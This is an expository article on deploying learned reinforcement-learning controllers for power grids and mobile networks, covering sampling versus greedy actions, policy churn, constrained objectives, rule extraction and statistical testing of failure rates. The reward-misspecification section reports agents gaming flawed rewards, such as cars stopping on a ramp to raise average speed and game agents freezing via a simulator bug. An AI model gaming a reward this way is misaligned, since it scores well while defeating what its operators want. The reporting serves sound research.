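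His agents had less training than is standard, and they left much probability on lower-ranked actions. Starpilot's policy was the most concentrated of the eight, and it scored about the same with or without sampling. The job-shop scheduling agents also did about equally well either way, partly because, as *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* notes, they choose among scheduling rules, and two different rules can select the same job. A concentrated policy is some evidence that turning off sampling will change little, though comparisons between different games cannot prove it.

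Random draws also affect what the agent learns. An agent whose orders to a generator vary by chance does better in training if it leaves room for its own errors, perhaps by keeping a line at 85% of its limit rather than 95%. Once the randomness is removed, the extra margin only adds expense. Removing it does more harm to an agent that relied on random draws to get out of bad situations.

The remedy is to evaluate the policy in the form in which it will run, but researchers often don't. Keshari examined the published code of twelve projects that use these games. Eleven test on new levels, and all eleven sample actions from the policy when testing policy-gradient agents. Nine of those do so without explicitly setting how actions are chosen at test time. The resulting scores are weak evidence of how well an agent will perform when run greedily.

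### Jumps, medians and rounding errors

Suppose that at 14:00 the logits are 2.000 for doing nothing, 1.999 for splitting the substation, and much lower for opening a line. If a slight change in a sensor reading swaps the top two logits, the softmax probability of a split rises by only about 0.05 percentage points, but an agent that chooses greedily goes from never splitting the substation to always splitting it.

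Zangooei and colleagues, who search trained agents for such jumps, note that real measurements contain noise from timing and limited precision. Someone who can influence the measurements might also exploit a jump to get an outsized share of a network's resources. An agent near a tie could switch back and forth between two layouts as readings fluctuate. An engineer can reduce this switching by requiring a new action to lead by some margin before it replaces the old one, but the action will still change at some observation, so only someone who knows the observation exactly can predict the greedy choice.

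With tanh squashing, there is a further complication over what "switching off" means. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) describes the squashed Gaussian as the most common distribution for continuous control. Developers usually deploy $\tanh(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean before squashing. Because tanh always rises, half of the draws fall below $\tanh(\mu)$, which makes it the median of the squashed distribution. The peak, or mode, is generally elsewhere. Setting the derivative of the log density to zero shows that it lies at $\tanh(u)$, where

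$$u = \mu + 2\sigma^2 \tanh(u).$$

For the generator with a $\mu$ of 1.10 and a $\sigma$ of 0.1, the median is 0.80 and the mode is 0.81. With a $\sigma$ of 1, the median is still 0.80 but the mode is 0.996, almost the maximum increase. *TAAC* (2021), a paper on continuous control, calls the tanh of the mean an "approximate" mode and uses it because the exact mode is difficult to obtain.

The approximation can fail badly. For example, suppose a policy with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ controls a battery whose orders run from −1 (full discharge) to 1 (full charge). The density of its orders has two peaks, near −0.96 and 0.96, each about twice as high as the density at zero. The sampled policy mostly charges or discharges hard, while the deployed one leaves the battery idle.

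Even greedy choice can give different actions for the same observation. Computers round after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on its order. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when added from left to right and 0.6 from right to left. Graphics processors split sums across many parallel units, and the order can change with the hardware, the software version or the number of observations in a batch. These differences change the action only when the two highest logits are almost equal. Keeping the hardware and software the same removes most of them, and investigators can recognise a near-tie afterwards from a log of the logits.

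### Reasons to keep some randomness

If the agent observes the full state and the environment's probabilities never change, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any stochastic one, because the average value of several actions cannot exceed the value of the best one. Randomness can help only where these conditions fail. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) lists several such cases, including opponents, hidden information and the need to break symmetries, and compares stochastic policies to mixed strategies in game theory.

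Suppose an attacker can damage one of two lines, and the operator has one crew, which can protect only one of them. The operator loses 10 if line A is damaged and 5 if line B is damaged. If the crew always guards A, an attacker who knows this hits B, and the operator loses 5. If the crew instead chooses at random, guarding A with probability two-thirds and B with probability one-third, the expected loss is about 3.3 whichever line the attacker chooses.

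Unpredictability helps only against an opponent who learns the policy, adapts to it and cannot find out which action was drawn before acting. Storms and equipment faults do not adapt to a policy. Neither does the simulator in the 2026 grid challenge, which draws its outages from a schedule, so an agent gains nothing there by being unpredictable. The argument for randomising is stronger against saboteurs, users who manipulate their traffic to gain radio capacity, and perhaps power station owners who could profit from predicting a grid company's orders. In these cases an operator can randomise among a few actions that engineers have already judged safe, with probabilities that a person has chosen, and does not need to sample from the full softmax of a neural network.

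Sampling can also help when the agent lacks relevant information. Suppose that a mobile base station stops responding because one of its two modules has failed, with equal probability, and the agent cannot tell which. Restarting the failed module fixes the fault, but restarting the other changes nothing, including what the agent observes. A deterministic policy without memory restarts the same module every time, so it fails in half of all cases. A policy that picks a module at random succeeds after two attempts on average. But an agent that remembers its last action can try one module and then the other, which takes 1.5 attempts on average and at most two.

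States that look alike are common in network control because sensors are incomplete and operators cannot observe every fault. Memory or an extra measurement is usually the better remedy, and randomness is at best an easy substitute where a wrong attempt is harmless. If two types of fault look alike and restarting the wrong module would cut off customers whose service still works, choosing the module at random would only spread the damage over both types.

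Breaking symmetries is the most practical of these reasons in communication networks. If two identical devices follow the same deterministic rule and their signals collide, they will retry at the same moment and collide again. If each picks one of two time slots at random, they avoid each other half the time. Wi-Fi works on this principle, with delays that engineers specified. The problem hardly arises on a grid with one central agent. Where several agents share a network, giving each a fixed slot or priority also works if someone can coordinate them. A limit on average cost can also make a random mixture of actions optimal, even for a single agent that observes everything.

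## Why an operator cannot write a learned policy's output directly

Suppose an engineer has switched off sampling, and the deployed agent does nothing whenever it receives the 14:00 observation. The operator wants it to split the substation instead. In a conventional controller, the engineer could lower a threshold or add a rule for this case. A trained neural network has no threshold or line of code for the 14:00 decision, because all of its parameters together determine the action. To change the action, the engineer has to change something earlier in the process, retrain the agent and see what it does.

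### From a wish to an action

An operator might want to keep every line within its limits at little expense. The designer turns this wish into a reward formula and chooses scenarios for the simulator. An algorithm then uses the agent's experience in those scenarios to adjust the parameters, which determine the logits and so the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for mobile networks, similarly describes the designer's task as translating a control problem into observations, actions, rewards, constraints and a time scale. People write these inputs to training, but the algorithm produces the rule that links observations to actions.

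| Lever | What the designer settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Which outcomes score well on average | How the agent achieves them, and anything the formula omits |
| Cost limit | The permitted average cost over many episodes | The cost of any particular episode |
| Training scenarios | The situations the agent practises | Its actions in other situations |
| Architecture | Which measurements can affect the output, and which actions exist | Which action follows which observation |
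| Random seed | Whether the same training run can be repeated | Whether that run produces the behaviour the operator wants |
| Checkpoint | Which saved version of the neural network runs | What that version does outside its evaluation episodes |

Architecture gives the firmest control. A neural network without an output for opening a line can never open one, and a neural network that does not receive wind forecasts cannot respond to them. But this control is crude because the restrictions apply in every situation, including those where opening the line would be right.

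Training scenarios provide little information about what happens outside their range. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately simple example, in which the agent picks a number between −5 and 5 and the reward has peaks at −2 and 2. The training data covered only numbers between −3 and 0, and the neural network that estimates returns became far too optimistic about numbers it had no data on. With a small entropy bonus, weighted at 0.1, the agent still settled on the peak at −2. When the weight was raised to 0.15, training drew on more of the untested numbers, the estimates diverged, and the policy moved away from both peaks. In ordinary training the agent could have tried those numbers and corrected the estimates, but no simulator covers every situation that will arise on a real grid.

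### A reward that measures the wrong thing

A reward formula only approximates what the operator wants, so an agent can score well while doing something the operator would never accept. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp among simulated human drivers. The goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

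Stopping a car can increase a reward based on average speed. As a made-up example, suppose one car merges with 19 others and all 20 then travel at 27 metres per second. If the car stays stopped on the ramp instead, the other 19 travel at 30 and the average across all 20 rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never completes its trip.

Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the real goal. In four of those cases, behavior was acceptable in agents up to a certain size and changed abruptly in larger ones. Pan and colleagues chose rewards with known flaws, so five in nine doesn't estimate how often a careful designer would fail. The abrupt change is a bigger problem for an operator, because tests on a small agent would not reveal how a larger one behaves. Checking that the reward and the real goal usually move together doesn't help much either, since the two were strongly correlated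 in most of the tasks.

Pan and colleagues distinguish rewards that weight the right aims wrongly, measure an aim by the wrong quantity, or cover only part of the system. All three faults could occur on a power grid. If the RL2Grid formula weighted cost too heavily, the agent could score higher by leaving a line overloaded. If a reward counts only the operator's own lines, the agent has a reason to push power onto a neighbour's lines.

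A learned agent can also exploit a quirk of its simulator without anyone choosing that trick. In the video game, some agents triggered a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it collected reward for surviving. The engineers of the 2026 grid controller also exploited a quirk, by keeping lines disconnected to cancel simulated attacks, but they did so knowingly and documented it.

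Adding a penalty for whatever went wrong often improves an agent's behaviour. However, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, points out that penalties do not guarantee that an agent will avoid unsafe actions, even after it has stopped exploring. A penalty only changes which behaviour scores best, and the agent may not have learned that behaviour.

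### Editing one decision changes others

Even with a perfect reward, the engineer would struggle to change the 14:00 decision alone, because the same parameters produce the action for every observation. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the agent has only two inputs, the loading of one line and the output of nearby wind farms, both as fractions of their maximum. It splits the substation if

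$$m = 1.0 \times \text{loading} - 1.2 \times \text{wind}$$

is positive, and otherwise does nothing. At 14:00 the loading is 1.04 and the wind is 0.90, so $m$ is −0.04 and the agent does nothing. At another time the loading is 0.85 and the wind is 0.72. Now $m$ is −0.014 and the agent again does nothing, which is correct because the line has room to spare.

Training changes each weight in proportion to its input. With a step size of 0.025, an update for the 14:00 case raises the weights from 1.0 and −1.2 to 1.026 and −1.1775. At 14:00 $m$ becomes 0.007, and the agent splits the substation as the operator wanted. But in the other case $m$ becomes 0.024, so the agent splits the substation there too. A smaller step does not help, because in this example any update of this kind large enough to change the 14:00 decision also changes the other one.

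Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, analyse the same mechanism in neural networks. If an update with step size $\eta$ pushes up the output $z$ for an observation $s$, the output for a different observation $\bar{s}$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta z(\bar{s}) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta z(\bar{s})^\top \nabla_\theta z(s).$$

The product of the two gradients measures how much the two observations rely on the same parameters. The second decision stays unchanged only if this product is close to zero or its action has a wide margin over the alternatives. Shared parameters are also the reason for using a neural network, because they let the agent apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones it has never seen.

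Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained two kinds of Q-learning agent on 15 Atari video games and measured how often a single update changed the top-scoring action. In a typical run, one update based on 32 recorded steps changed that action in about 10% of all states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the method, how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

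Much of this churn did not improve the policy. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states. Most of these changes were between actions with different effects. Churn fell when Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest. It fell much further when they trained only a linear function instead of a deep neural network, so deep networks are far more prone to churn than the two-input example suggests.

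These rates matter for repairs, although they come from video games and a neural network does not churn once training has ended. If the 5% rate carried over to a grid agent, an engineer who made one more update and replayed one day's 288 observations would find about 14 changed actions. The operator would then have to check the whole policy again, including the decisions nobody meant to change.

Tang and Berseth propose a partial remedy called CHAIN. While the neural network learns from one batch of data, CHAIN penalises changes in its outputs on a separate batch. This reduced churn and improved learning on a range of tasks, but a penalty on sampled data does not guarantee that any particular decision will stay the same. Later work also treats churn as a normal feature of training that designers should measure. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026), for example,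 tracks how often the policy's actions change and uses this to set the amount of data in each update.

### Seeds and checkpoints

An engineer who trains twice with the same reward, scenarios and architecture can get two different policies, because the random seed sets the initial parameters and influences the experience the agent collects. Hussing and colleagues trained agents to make a simulated cheetah run and started three of them from the same position. One began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. The designer specified none of these movements, and the reward did not need to favor one over another.

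On a grid, two training runs with similar returns might relieve the same overload by splitting different substations. Staff who had learned to anticipate one agent would have to start again with its successor. Seed variation also makes the other means of control harder to use. If a designer changes the reward, retrains and sees fewer overloads, the improvement may be due to the new seed. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable on the same hardware and software, but a small change to the reward can still change the course of training.

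More randomness in the policy can make separate training runs more alike. Suppose that one run values two actions at 10.0 and 9.5, and another values them at 9.5 and 10.0. Greedy agents from the two runs would always choose different actions. With a softmax at a temperature of 0.1, the runs give the first action probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 62% and 38%. Hussing and colleagues prove a general bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. If the temperature is at least the largest difference between the two runs' values divided by $\kappa$, the divergence between their policies is at most $2\kappa$.

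A single training run has no access to the value estimates from other runs, so the method, QED, uses the disagreement between two value estimates within one run. On 18 simulated movement tasks with ten seeds each, it cut the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude. The actions also became more similar, so the reduction did not come only from making every policy more random. The strongest settings lowered returns by about 5% with one training algorithm and by more than 10% with another. QED gives an operator more consistent behaviour from one version to the next, but the designer still does not choose what that behaviour will be.

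Each training run also produces a long series of policies, and someone has to pick one. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to pick on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 seeds each: take the last policy, take the one that scored best during training, or take the one that scored best in separate validation episodes. To judge the choices, they estimated every policy's true return from 500 starting states.

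Returns rose and fell during training. Echevarrieta and colleagues scored how far the latest policy had declined, from 0 if it was the best so far to 1 if it was no better than the average of all policies so far. The median score ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-landing task to 0.44 on a two-legged walker. Choosing a policy by validation gave a better one than taking the last in 66% of untied comparisons when the decline was small, and in all of them when it was large. Validation needed only five episodes per check and added about 20% to the resources used in training.

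Validating policies before choosing one is an easy improvement, and an operator should insist on it. But validation ranks policies by average return, and five episodes will rarely reveal an action that causes trouble once in a thousand. Two checkpoints with equal returns may also act differently in many states, because a policy's actions keep changing substantially during training even after its scores level off.

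### Limits on average cost

A designer who does not want to trade safety against reward can state a separate limit. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ to the usual reward, and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost of an episode:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

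Suppose an agent can handle a difficult evening in two ways. It can pay a power station to reduce output, which gives a return of 80 and a cost of 0, or it can leave a line overloaded, which gives a return of 100 but counts as a violation with a cost of 1. The limit $d$ on expected cost is 0.1. If the agent overloads the line with probability $p$, the expected return is $80 + 20p$ and the expected cost is $p$, so the best permitted policy has $p = 0.1$. Its expected return is 82, and its expected cost is exactly at the limit. Over 1,000 such evenings, it overloads the line about 100 times, and each time the cost is ten times the limit.

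The policy here correctly solves the problem as the designer stated it, so training has not failed. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a similar example with a limit of 0.5, in which the best policy takes the costly action half the time.

Switching off sampling, so that the agent always takes its most probable action, changes the result unpredictably. With a limit of 0.1, that action is to pay the power station, so the agent never overloads the line. With a limit of 0.6, the best policy overloads the line 60% of the time. Without sampling, the agent overloads it every evening, and the average cost rises to 1.0, which exceeds the limit.

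The usual Lagrangian training method subtracts the cost, weighted by $\lambda$, from the return and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. In the example, overloading is always the better choice when $\lambda$ is below 20, and paying is always better when it is above 20. At exactly 20 the two choices score equally, so the weight alone cannot hold $p$ at 0.1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods do not formally guarantee safety, either during training or for the resulting policy.

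A limit $d$ on average cost also restricts how often individual episodes can have high costs. Because costs cannot be negative, the probability that an episode costs $x$ or more is at most $d/x$. With a limit of 0.1, at most 10% of episodes can cost 1 or more, and at most 0.1% can cost 100 or more. Even 0.1% may be too many if a cost of 100 represents a blackout. In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) criticise average limits because a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe episodes. A claim that a method is safe "with high probability" may also refer only to the average. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means that the policies are highly likely to keep the average cost within the limit, but single episodes may still exceed it.

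One alternative is a chance constraint, which caps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses one because a policy with a small expected cost can still have a considerable probability of unsafe episodes. However, the constraint does not limit how far the cost exceeds the threshold, and a 10% cap would still allow the policy in the example.

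An agent that is allowed to fail in some share of episodes may even fail on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which giving up has a cost of 0, while trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the designer requires success in at least 25% of episodes and minimises average cost, the only optimal policy gives up half the time. Schmid and colleagues propose counting cost only in safe episodes, because a drone's battery use doesn't matter if it crashes. With that change, always trying is an optimal policy, and it succeeds in 50% of episodes. An operator who asks a grid agent to prevent blackouts in 99% of weeks, and also to save money, should consider whether the cheapest way to comply is to allow blackouts in the 1% of weeks when preventing them is most expensive.

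McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a much stricter requirement, that the accumulated cost must never exceed a budget $B$ at any point in any episode:

$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \;\text{ for every } k\right) = 1.$$

With a budget of 0.1, the agent in the example could never overload the line, and its return would fall from 82 to 80. Randomness would also no longer help, because if a random policy never exceeds the budget, every action it might draw is within the budget, and the agent can always take the best of them. McMahan and Zhu prove that some deterministic policy is therefore optimal, provided that the agent keeps track of the cost so far. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case, but their algorithms are efficient when the costs are not too finely graded. Policies trained to meet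 average limits or chance constraints can exceed this stricter budget by any amount.

### The comparison with conventional optimisers

A defender of learned policies could reply that nobody writes a conventional optimiser's output by hand either. An engineer who asks a solver for the cheapest dispatch of 62 generators does not know the answer beforehand and would struggle to explain afterwards why one generator should run at 71% and another at 64%, yet grid companies rely on such solvers.

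The solver minimises an objective $f(x)$ subject to written constraints $g_i(x) \le 0$, so the engineer knows that any solution it returns will satisfy them, up to a small numerical tolerance. If it finds no solution, it reports that. If the operator decides at noon that a line must stay below 95% for the rest of the day, the engineer adds one constraint and every later solution satisfies it. The engineer cannot add a constraint to a trained neural network in this way. The engineer can retrain the network with a new penalty or add a separate mechanism, such as projection, to correct its actions, but in the second case the guarantee comes from the added mechanism.

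An optimiser's constraints apply only to its model of the grid, so a wrong forecast or simplified physics can still lead to a real overload. Engineers sometimes replace strict constraints with penalties so that the solver always returns a solution, but that solution may violate the original constraints. The 2026 grid controller ranks simulated layouts with a formula instead of optimising under constraints, and it may choose one that leaves a line overloaded if the alternatives are worse. An engineer can still read and change that formula.

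In their mobile-network survey, Lu and colleagues accept that conventional methods remain effective in well-defined conditions but argue that these methods become hard to design and maintain when traffic, objectives and constraints keep changing. This difficulty is a good reason to want a learned policy, but the same changes mean that an operator will want to revise the policy's behaviour often, which is difficult with a neural network.

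### Turning a policy into readable rules

One response is to train a neural network and then replace it with something an engineer can read. DeRAN, which Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) present in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, does this in mobile networks for slicing, which divides radio capacity among groups of services, and for handover, which moves a phone from one cell to another.

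DeRAN records the observations and outputs of a trained agent, the teacher. Small neural networks condense the raw measurements into a few concepts that engineers have named, such as the load on a neighbouring cell, each with a value between 0 and 1. A search then looks for short formulas or IF–THEN rules that reproduce the teacher's outputs from these concepts. For slicing, the score of the service group that needs short delays became

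$$z = 1.74u + 1.26u^2 + 0.62uv - 0.74q,$$

where $u$ is the stress on that group, $v$ is the load on the slices and $q$ is the quality of the radio channel. For handover, DeRAN produced three rules for switching cells, and the phone otherwise stays where it is. One rule switches if the neighbouring cell's signal score leads by more than 0.12 and its load is below 0.47. Another switches if the current signal is below 0.32 and the neighbour's is above 0.58.

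An engineer can tell without running these rules that the second one will move a phone with a poor signal into a crowded cell, because it has no condition on load. If the operator objects, the engineer can add a condition to that rule without changing the others, which is the kind of edit a neural network does not allow.

Lu and colleagues tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones. It kept 78% of the teacher's reward on slicing and 87% on handover. Part of the loss on slicing came from keeping the policy readable. When they replaced the formulas with a neural network that used the same concepts, the reward rose to 87% of the teacher's, but the number of symbols needed to write the policy rose from 56 to 3,217. On handover, the rules did as well as a neural network.

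The formulas alone were less safe than the teacher, so DeRAN also corrects the actions they produce. Written rules fix simple violations, such as shares of capacity that do not add up to the total. Another small neural network then estimates the risk that the action will break a service target. If the risk is too high, DeRAN replays a past action that worked in the most similar recorded situation.

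| Policy for slicing | Share of teacher's reward | Throughput target missed | Delay target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN | 78% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| DeRAN without action correction | 62% | 17.6% | 15.8% |

Correction also mattered for handover. The 99th-percentile delay was 172 milliseconds for the teacher, 135 for DeRAN, and 265 for DeRAN without the replayed actions. Making the policy readable did not make it safe, and the corrections produced the improvement over the teacher.

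The policy is also less transparent than its rules make it appear. Neural networks still compute the concepts, although each receives only the measurements that engineers assigned to it. When DeRAN replays a past action, the result depends on another neural network and a stored history, so the rules no longer determine what happens. Handover is a choice between two options and slicing sets three numbers, but there is no comparable result here for a substation with 65,000 reconfigurations, where the set of rules might be too long for a person to read.

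DeRAN's determinism is not what makes it easier to control. The teacher would also be deterministic if it always took its top-scoring action, but no engineer could edit one of its decisions. A random policy can also stay within a limit. If the agent in the cost example drew only between two power stations, either of which would relieve the line, it would stay within its limit every evening, whatever probability it gave each station.

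## Testing a policy by running it

Suppose the agent controls a simulated grid for a week and the grid stays up. This tests the policy on one sequence of wind, demand and outages and, if the policy is stochastic, one sequence of its own random draws. Rerunning the same week with a new seed could produce a draw that disconnects a power line. A second week is a new test even for a deterministic policy, because the weather and outages differ.

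A single failure is more informative than a single success because it proves that the policy can fail, but neither shows how often it fails. To estimate the failure rate, a tester has to define failure in advance (for example, as a grid collapse or a line overloaded for more than 15 minutes), run many episodes and count the failures.

### How many clean episodes are enough

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes and the episodes are independent, the chance of $N$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^N$. The tester chooses a small probability $\delta$, such as 10%, and rules out every failure rate that would produce a clean record with a probability below $\delta$. The highest rate that remains is

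$$p_{\max} = 1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

At 90% confidence, one week without a failure shows only that the weekly failure rate is below 90%. After 45 such weeks, that upper limit falls to just under 5%. On a grid that runs all year, a weekly failure rate of 5% would still mean two or three failures a year.

The confidence level describes how reliably the test catches bad policies. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has about a 10% chance of getting through 45 episodes without a failure. The probability that a policy is bad despite passing also depends on what share of the tested policies are bad.

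Stricter claims need far more episodes. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.01%, at 95% confidence, takes $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.9999$, or about 30,000, episodes without a failure. If each episode lasts a week, that is about 574 years of grid operation, so the episodes have to be simulated. If simulating each five-minute step takes a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 70 days, though many processors could share the work.

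If some episodes fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $k$ failures in $N$ episodes, it is the rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{N-j} = \delta.$$

With no failures, this reduces to the formula above. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many episodes are needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

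| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The common shortcut of adding a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate does not work for rare failures. After 45 episodes without a failure, it gives a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty.

The same calculation applies to a conventional controller. The 2026 grid controller failed in 9.1% of its 208 final test episodes. If those episodes were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate at 90% confidence is about 12%.

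GS and colleagues suggest saving computing time by adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. If the tester checks the bound after every batch, the actual confidence is lower than stated. With checks at 45 and 77 episodes, a policy with a true failure rate of 5% would pass with a probability of 14.5% instead of 10%. The tester should fix the number of episodes beforehand or use a bound designed for repeated checks.

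### Test conditions and real conditions

The bounds assume that the episodes are independent and drawn from the same distribution as the conditions in which the policy will run. GS and colleagues make the episodes independent by resetting the simulator before each one and drawing a new starting state and new noise. Independence is harder to achieve with recorded data. If a tester cuts 45 weeks out of two mild winters, the weeks share much of their weather, so they provide less evidence than 45 independent tests.

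Choosing among policies also undermines the bound. Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies that each fail in 5% of episodes and runs each for 45 episodes. The chance that at least one has no failures is about 88%. The engineer can avoid this by using one set of episodes to pick a policy and a fresh set to test it.

Another mistake is to count runs instead of conditions when the conditions vary. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes on each of ten grid layouts and the policy performs well enough on all ten. The 10,000 episodes measure performance on those layouts precisely, but they cover only ten layouts. Even if the tester knew the performance on each one exactly, the policy could still fall short on up to 21% of new layouts, at 90% confidence. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that accounts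 for both the limited number of conditions and the limited number of runs in each. A simple navigation example in the paper uses 250 conditions with 1,000 runs each. The guarantee covers a new condition only if it comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

Running a policy in a simulator cannot test it on anything the simulator leaves out, however many episodes are run. The simulators in the grid competitions, for example, leave out voltage control, so even 30,000 clean episodes would not test an agent on it.

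### Certificates for accepting a policy

GS and colleagues, from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Ericsson, designed CORE-RL for a buyer who cannot inspect the policy. For example, a vendor might sell a mobile operator software that adjusts antenna tilt but keep its neural network secret. The operator runs whole episodes in its own simulator, sending the software observations and receiving actions. An episode fails if the agent does not complete its task or its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget. This budget applies to each episode, unlike the limits on average cost.

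Counting both task failures and safety violations matters because an agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. An agent that ends every episode immediately breaks no safety limit but never completes its task. One policy for a simulated walking robot failed its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

GS and colleagues tested twelve policies, one for each combination of four training methods and three simulated robots. They ran each policy for 10,000 episodes in each of nine noise settings. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. Without added noise, two of the twelve passed. A third policy failed in 4.6% of episodes, but its upper bound was 5.1%. This bound includes a correction for testing each policy in nine settings. Without the correction, the 90% bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

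The certificates were also fragile. One of the two successful policies, which steers a robot to a goal, failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise. Random errors in its actions barely changed that rate, but when GS and colleagues added random errors to its observations, scaled to 5% of each measurement's range, it failed in 39% of episodes. An operator whose sensors are noisier than the simulated ones could not rely on the original certificate.

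The result depends on the safety budget too. For the walking robot's successful policy under small bounded disturbances, the upper bound averaged 3.2% with a budget of 100 and 80% with a budget of 25, the average cost limit in training. CORE-RL also gives a lower bound on average reward, but this bound gets looser as the range of possible rewards grows. The policy that steers a robot to a goal had an average reward of 21.7 but a lower bound of −278, which is too low to be useful to a buyer.

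*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) studies industrial plants that have a conventional controller to fall back on. The plant operator first writes a "contract" that sets the mix of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% in the experiments) and an error allowance for the certification procedure (10%).

A search then simulates the policy with different amounts of sensor noise, delay and drift. It concentrates on conditions that are likely under the contract and close to the boundary between success and failure. A separate neural network turns the results into a risk score $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. To find out how far to trust this score, Jang and colleagues compare it with the known outcomes for 500 other policies and derive a margin $q$. The decision is

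$$\text{deploy if } \hat p + q \le 0.05, \qquad \text{reject if } \hat p > 0.05,$$

and in all other cases to abstain and use the fallback controller.

The margin $q$ is roughly the 90th percentile of the errors on the 500 policies, where the error is $1-\hat p$ for an unsafe policy and zero for a safe one. The rule can deploy an unsafe policy only if its error is larger than $q$. If the new policy comes from the same source as the 500, the probability of this is at most 10%.

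In simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies. Without the option to abstain, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 16.4%.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It limits the probability that a candidate is both unsafe and deployed, averaged over many candidates. If the procedure deployed only 20% of candidates, half of those could be unsafe without exceeding the 10% limit. The 500 policies came from 18 training configurations with different seeds, so the guarantee would not cover a policy that another vendor trained differently. When the real conditions differed from the contract by 30%, 19.4% of deployments were unsafe, and regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2%.

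DEPLOY-RL's search needs only about 152 simulated runs per policy, but its calibration needs many more. Jang and colleagues consider the known outcomes reliable with 500 or more scenarios per policy, or at least 250,000 runs for 500 policies. For an operator with one policy and a fast simulator, counting failures directly is simpler, and the result applies to that specific policy. Neither method has results on a power, telecom or transport network.

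### Searching for rare failures

In ordinary testing, most of the time goes to uneventful episodes. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs. A tester would need about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100.

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the test and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that 1% of weeks are stormy, and that a grid agent fails in 1% of stormy weeks and in no others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the tester makes half of the simulated weeks stormy, the agent fails in one week out of 200. Stormy weeks are now 50 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts for only 1/50, and the estimate is again 1 in 10,000. In general, the estimate from $N$ runs is

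$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the test.

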